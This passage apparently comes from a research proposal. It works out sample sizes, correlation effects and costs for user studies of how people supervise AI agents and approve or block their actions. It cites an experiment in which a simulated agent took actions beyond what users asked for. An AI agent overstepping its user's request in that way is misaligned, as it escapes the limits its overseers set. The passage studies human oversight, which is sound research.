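The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some indication of whether it is realistic. In this experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who set standing rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these seven actions than people who approved each action separately (interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

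That interval is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be if the decisions were independent, assuming the other two groups were equal in size. This implies a correlation of about 0.17 between decisions, which would raise the number of people needed per group from 115 to about 142. Yan's experiment shows that groups of fewer than 40 can be large enough to detect a very large difference, but an interval of 12 points either way is too wide to detect a difference the size of the ledger's. Some studies of approval are even smaller, such as *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which had 16 participants.

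Giving each person more cases helps less than recruiting more people. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the unsafe cases from six to 12 per person lowers the number of people needed in each group from 115 to 81, and no number of cases can lower it below 46. Longer sessions would also tire people.

Two other aims could require larger groups. Researchers would need about 172 people per group to show that a layout doesn't reduce legitimate approvals by more than five percentage points, if the true approval rate is 87.5% for both layouts and each person judges six sound reports. They may also want to detect the effect of moving a sentence, which may well be smaller than the effect of the ledger's whole redesign. If it is half as large, each group needs about 480 people.

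Researchers could compare the three caveat positions across all six layouts by pooling the verdict-first and verdict-last versions of each, which would take 115 people per position, or 345 in all. But testing whether the best position for the caveat depends on where the verdict is would take about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size. It may be better to start with two layouts, verdict first with the caveat last and the reverse, because limited attention and belief updating predict opposite results for them. That would take 230 people.

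Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each person judged 18 reports in half an hour, at the $15 hourly rate that Wang and colleagues paid, 230 people would cost about $1,700 before fees. Making faults realistically rare would raise the cost. If only one report in 20 were faulty, each person would have to judge 120 reports to see six faults, which would take over an hour at the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision.
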